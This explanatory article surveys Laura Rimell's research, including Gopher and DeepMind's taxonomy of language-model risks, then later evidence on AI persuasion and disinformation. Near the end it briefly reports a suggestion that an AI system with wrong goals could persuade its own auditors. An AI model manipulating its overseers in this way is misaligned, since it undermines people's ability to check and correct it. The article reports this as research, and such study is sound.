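On the scientific abstracts, only about five of the 128 tokenisations contributed much to the sum, and the best one alone gave most of the improvement. Much of the gap therefore arises because the tokeniser's first choice isn't always the sequence to which the language model gives the highest probability. Cao and Rimell called for tokenisers that take more account of context, and suggested that researchers might be underestimating how well language models handle unfamiliar text. They expected tokenisation to matter more in languages with more complex words, but tested only English and German,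 and did not measure the effect on practical tasks. Later papers that cite their work include *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023) and *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024).

### Dialogue and translation

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Pretraining the Noisy Channel Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, worked on programs that book trains or find restaurants through conversation. Models that predict a reply directly from the conversation tend to prefer short, generic replies. The team, which included Rimell, used Bayes' rule to divide the problem between two models:

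p(reply | conversation) ∝ p(conversation | reply) · p(reply)

The first factor penalises generic replies, because a reply that could follow almost any conversation makes this particular conversation improbable. The second favours natural sentences. In practice, the team also used a direct model to propose replies. The combination was more accurate on three datasets than a single direct model with about the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

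At the start of training, a language model only learns to predict each token according to its overall frequency. In *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, Meister and colleagues supplied this information in advance. They set the initial bias, a number that the network adds to each token's score, to the logarithm of the token's frequency. Compared with models that had the usual starting values, these models reached higher scores earlier in training on five of six translation datasets, and their final results were as good or better on five of six.

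### Gopher

Rimell also took part in a much larger project. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, December 2021) presented Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The researchers tested it on 152 tasks. Results from earlier language models had been published for 124 of these, and Gopher beat the best of them on 100.

To isolate the effect of size, the team compared Gopher with smaller models they had trained on the same text. Gopher improved on the best of these by more than 25% on 79 tasks and did not improve on 16. The gains were large in medicine, science and the humanities. On a high-school reading exam, a model with 7.1 billion parameters answered 30.6% of questions correctly and Gopher answered 71.6%. The gains were smaller in mathematics, logic and common sense, and on some tasks, including abstract algebra, Gopher did worse than a smaller model. Rae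 and colleagues thought that scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning. By late 2026, newer language models were proving conjectures that had been open for decades.

The paper's contributions section lists Rimell as one of nine research advisors, one of six people responsible for the abstract, introduction, background and conclusion, and one of six who worked on distributional bias. It does not list her under the design of the model, the training software or the dataset.

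Distributional bias is bias that appears only across many samples of a model's output. "The woman is a nurse" is fine on its own, but a model may associate women with certain jobs far too often. The team gave the models openings such as "The [occupation] was a" and compared how likely they were to continue with male or female words. They found no consistent relation between a model's size and its bias, and changing "was" to "is" changed the measured result. In another test, the models had to work out whom a pronoun referred to, and Gopher was less accurate when the right answer contradicted a gender stereotype. Rae and colleagues concluded that making a model larger does not remove biased language, and that tests built on fixed sentence patterns are a fragile way to measure it.

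## What was her part in DeepMind's work on the risks of language models?

Rimell co-wrote two DeepMind papers on the risks of language models. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor et al., 2021) describes 21 ways in which these models were already harming people or might later do so. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato et al., 2022) is a shorter, peer-reviewed version presented at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Laura Weidinger is the first author on both papers, and Rimell is eighteenth of 23.

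Neither paper lists each author's contributions or explains the author order, so it is impossible to tell which parts Rimell wrote or how much she shaped the whole. The Gopher paper does list her among the people who worked on distributional bias, a problem the risk report also covers.

A search found no talks, interviews or posts in which Rimell discusses AI risk. For a podcast episode on language models and their ethical problems, DeepMind interviewed Weidinger and two of her co-authors on the report, but not Rimell. The two papers are good evidence of what the group was willing to publish, but only weak evidence of Rimell's own opinions.

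### How the group built and used its taxonomy

The group began work in autumn 2020 and finished the report in summer 2021. According to the 2022 paper by Weidinger and colleagues, they first held workshops at DeepMind, where researchers listed risks that had already appeared in language models and tried to foresee others. They then read widely to look for gaps in the list. The two papers draw on work in linguistics, computer science, philosophy, political science and gender studies, as well as policy papers and news reports.

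The result was a taxonomy, or classification, with six areas. The group labelled each risk as observed, if it had already appeared in practice, or anticipated, if researchers still had to establish how likely it was and when it would matter. These labels describe the evidence and not the severity, so an anticipated risk may be the more serious one. The table gives the areas and labels from 2021:

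| Area | How the harm arises | Observed | Anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model reproduces unjust or abusive language from its training text | 4 | 0 |
| Information hazards | The model reveals or infers private or dangerous information | 1 | 2 |
| Misinformation harms | The model gives a high probability to false or misleading statements | 3 | 0 |
| Malicious uses | People deliberately use the model to do harm | 0 | 4 |
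| Human-computer interaction harms | People trust a conversational program too much or treat it as human | 1 | 2 |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Widely used applications benefit some groups more than others, and running them uses energy | 2 | 2 |

In 2022 the group renamed the first area "Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion" and the last "Environmental and Socioeconomic harms". They had merged some risks and split another, so the paper's headings list only 20, but they still gave the total as 21. They also reclassified cheaper disinformation as an observed risk and unequal access to the benefits of language models as an anticipated one.

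To help people find remedies, the group traced risks to their origins, such as the choice of training text, the training method or the way people use the finished model. For example, a model that reveals someone's telephone number may have memorised it from the training text. Developers can delete such details before training, or train the model with differential privacy, a mathematical method that limits how much anyone can learn about one individual from the trained model.

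Now suppose that a model correctly guesses a user's religion from the way they write. It can do this from patterns in other people's text, even if its training data contained nothing about this user, so deleting the user's details would not prevent the guess. Developers would have to stop the model from making such guesses, or restrict the applications that rely on them. To the user, the two cases may look like the same loss of privacy.

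A risk is sometimes best addressed after its point of origin, because a later remedy can be easier. A remedy for one problem can also make another worse. For example, filters for abusive language are especially likely to flag harmless African American English by mistake, so a developer who uses them to make a model less offensive may also make it less useful to people who speak that dialect. In its announcement of the report, DeepMind (2021) acknowledged that remedies needed more work and that existing tests could not properly assess some important risks, including the risk that people believe a model's false statements.

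### Exclusionary norms

Two of the 21 risks depend especially closely on how language works, but Rimell's training in linguistics is not evidence that she wrote about either.

The first is that a model can exclude people without insulting anyone. In an invented example from the report, a user asks what a family is, and the model answers that it is a man and a woman who get married and have children. This leaves out single parents, same-sex couples and couples without children. The phrase "women doctors" has a similar effect, because it implies that doctors are normally men.

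A language model learns to match the patterns in its training text, so a more accurate model will also learn these norms more accurately. Weidinger and colleagues suggested that the method of choosing words may then strengthen the norms. Suppose a model gives 60% probability to the answer about a married man and woman, and 40% to all other descriptions of a family. A program that picks answers at random according to these probabilities will describe some other family about four times in ten, while one that always picks the most probable answer will never do so.

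This can't be the whole explanation. According to the report's appendix, always choosing the most likely words often works badly, and methods that allow a little variation give better results. With those methods, other families appear, but the majority's norm is still the usual answer.

The group labelled this risk as observed, but much of their evidence came from other kinds of program. Some programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to could treat "Max" only as "he" or "she", not "they". Some facial recognition tools recognised only two genders. The main evidence from a language model was that GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, often answered factual questions with a common name such as "America" when the right answer was a rare one, such as a town in Namibia. This bias towards frequent words makes the problem with families plausible but does not directly demonstrate it.

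Norms also change, and a model that learns from old text may preserve the old ones. "Queer" was once widely used as a slur, and many LGBT people now use it to describe themselves. The group worried that models could slow such changes. If people pick up a model's language, their own writing will carry it into the training text for later models. The report cites research in which language models did worse on text written after their training data. Training the models on newer text helped, but making them larger did not.

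Other remedies include further training on carefully written answers. For the question "What makes a person beautiful?", for instance, the writer can explain that beauty is subjective instead of describing one ideal. But developers would lose some useful guesses if they removed every assumption. A model that guesses that "Ludwig" is a Western man, for example, will usually be right.

### Lower performance for some languages and groups

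In another invented exchange from the report, a user asks in Czech whether dolphins are fish or mammals, and the model replies that it doesn't know. When the user asks in English, it explains that dolphins are mammals and breathe through lungs.

The group distinguished between language that a community uses and language about that community. A model may be poor at Swahili, or it may be good at English but answer questions about Kurdish history less well than questions about American history. Both problems often arise because the training text contains too little by or about the people concerned.

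Training data can be scarce even for a widely spoken language. Seychellois Creole has little digitised text. Javanese has more than 80 million speakers, but the group reported that nobody had made a systematic effort to create labelled training data for it. Companies have less reason to invest in a language if its speakers can also use a product in English. Model design may contribute too. Weidinger and colleagues added in 2022 that tokenisation may suit English better than languages with more complex words. Cao and Rimell had also expected tokenisation to matter more in such languages, but the 2022 paper cites other researchers for this point.

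Performance can also vary within a language, for example with a speaker's dialect, age, social class or education. Anti-discrimination law typically doesn't cover class or education, so people who get worse service for those reasons may have no legal remedy.

The evidence for this risk was stronger than the evidence for exclusionary norms. GPT models and T5, a language model from Google, performed better in English than in other languages. Extra training improved their results in some of those languages, but not to the level of their English results. Speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft all worked worse for African American speakers than for white Americans.

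One workaround is to translate a question into English, generate an answer and translate it back. This may help, but a word and its translation can stand for different concepts, so the answer may still be less useful than it would be to an English speaker.

Users can also hide the problem by adapting to the program. People in India often switch languages according to their mood and the situation, but may use only the language a program handles best. If researchers ask only whether these users got a useful answer, they will overestimate how well the program works. The report recommends asking how users changed their wording to get that answer.

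### Limits and criticism

Weidinger and colleagues called their taxonomy "merely a starting point" and expected to update it. They did not weigh risks against benefits, so their report does not show whether language models do more harm than good. They covered risks from operating models, but not the working conditions of people who label training data or computer hardware supply chains. They also excluded models that combine language with images or robotics, risks that depend on capabilities several years away, and risks from superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities).

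Some researchers would consider the last two exclusions sensible. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, presented at the same conference in 2024, Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues argued that governments were paying too much attention to speculative catastrophes and too little to existing harms.

But it is hard to judge which capabilities are years away. In 2021 the group wrote that code from language models still needed human correction, and listed help with cyberattacks as an anticipated risk. Fortune (2026), citing Reuters and the security company Gambit Security, reported that Russian-speaking criminals had that year used the AI coding assistant Cursor to break into a Belgian chemical company and six other firms.

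Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023) made a different criticism in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*. They called such taxonomies invaluable as maps but "too broad for individual risk assessments". The danger of a false statement, for example, may be high when someone asks a model for political information and low when a novelist asks for a story.

They proposed writing a short card for each risk. A card states whom the risk could harm, how and under what conditions, and gives examples of prompts and harmful outputs. A card about the model's definition of a family might warn against using it in a program that helps people apply for benefits, because a single parent could conclude they don't qualify. The same definition would matter much less in a tool for writing historical fiction.

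The criticism is fair, although the group had largely anticipated it. They had excluded risks that depend on specific applications and called for better tools to assess risks. Derczynski and colleagues also used the 2021 taxonomy to classify their cards, so they were adding to it. Still, the group had hoped to help organisations make responsible decisions, and an organisation about to release a particular product needs more detail than a list of 21 risks can provide.

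### Later evidence on manipulation

The group discussed manipulation in two of the six areas and labelled it "anticipated" in both. Under malicious uses, they suggested that someone could train a model to imitate a particular person, test messages on the imitation, and send the real person whichever message worked best. Under human-computer interaction, they suggested that people might trust a program because it seemed human, and the program could then influence their opinions or get them to reveal private information.

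By 2026 there was much better evidence that language models can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI system, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. In a second experiment, the researchers let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

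| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the last of the four experiments, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

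The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

This confirms the group's general concern, but not the mechanisms they had proposed. The AI did not need to imitate anyone the participants knew. The researchers had also instructed it to persuade by providing information, so the results offer little evidence about whether a program could exploit trust or steer people by subtler means. Persuading someone with information isn't necessarily manipulation, although a manipulator could use the same ability.

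Hackenburg and colleagues also raised the possibility that an AI system with the wrong goals could persuade the people who audit it. This is similar to the long-term risks that the 2021 report left to other researchers.

### Later evidence on disinformation

In 2021 it was unclear whether language models would make disinformation cheaper, and some researchers expected that hiring people would still cost less. Weidinger and colleagues thought that a model might save money by writing hundreds of drafts for a person to choose from. They were particularly worried about false majorities, in which a flood of automated messages makes an opinion look popular. This had already happened without large language models in 2017, when automated submissions overwhelmed an American public consultation on internet regulation.

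In 2022 the group changed the label to "observed", largely on the basis of evidence it had already cited in 2021. In one case, a student had used GPT-3 to write a blog post that reached the top of Hacker News, a technology news site, and few readers noticed that a program had written it. Such cases showed that a model could produce convincing text, but not that anyone was using one to run a disinformation campaign.

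Influence campaigns have since used language models. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts from Russia that were promoting the International Burke Institute, which describes itself as an "expert community" based in Israel. Fortune reported that OpenAI considered the institute the core of a Russian influence operation. The campaign criticised the United States and NATO on Telegram and X and used AI to generate material supporting the German far-right party Alternative für Deutschland.

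The case supports the group's prediction that people would use language models for disinformation. It doesn't show that ChatGPT made the campaign cheaper or more effective, which would require figures for the campaign's costs and its influence on readers. The operation also relied on an institute with a respectable name, an old way of making propaganda look credible.

OpenAI's response matches the 2022 paper's main remedy, which was to limit access to models and monitor how people use them. But a company can ban people only from its own service, and these users had already evaded OpenAI's restriction on Russia with VPNs, which disguise a user's location.
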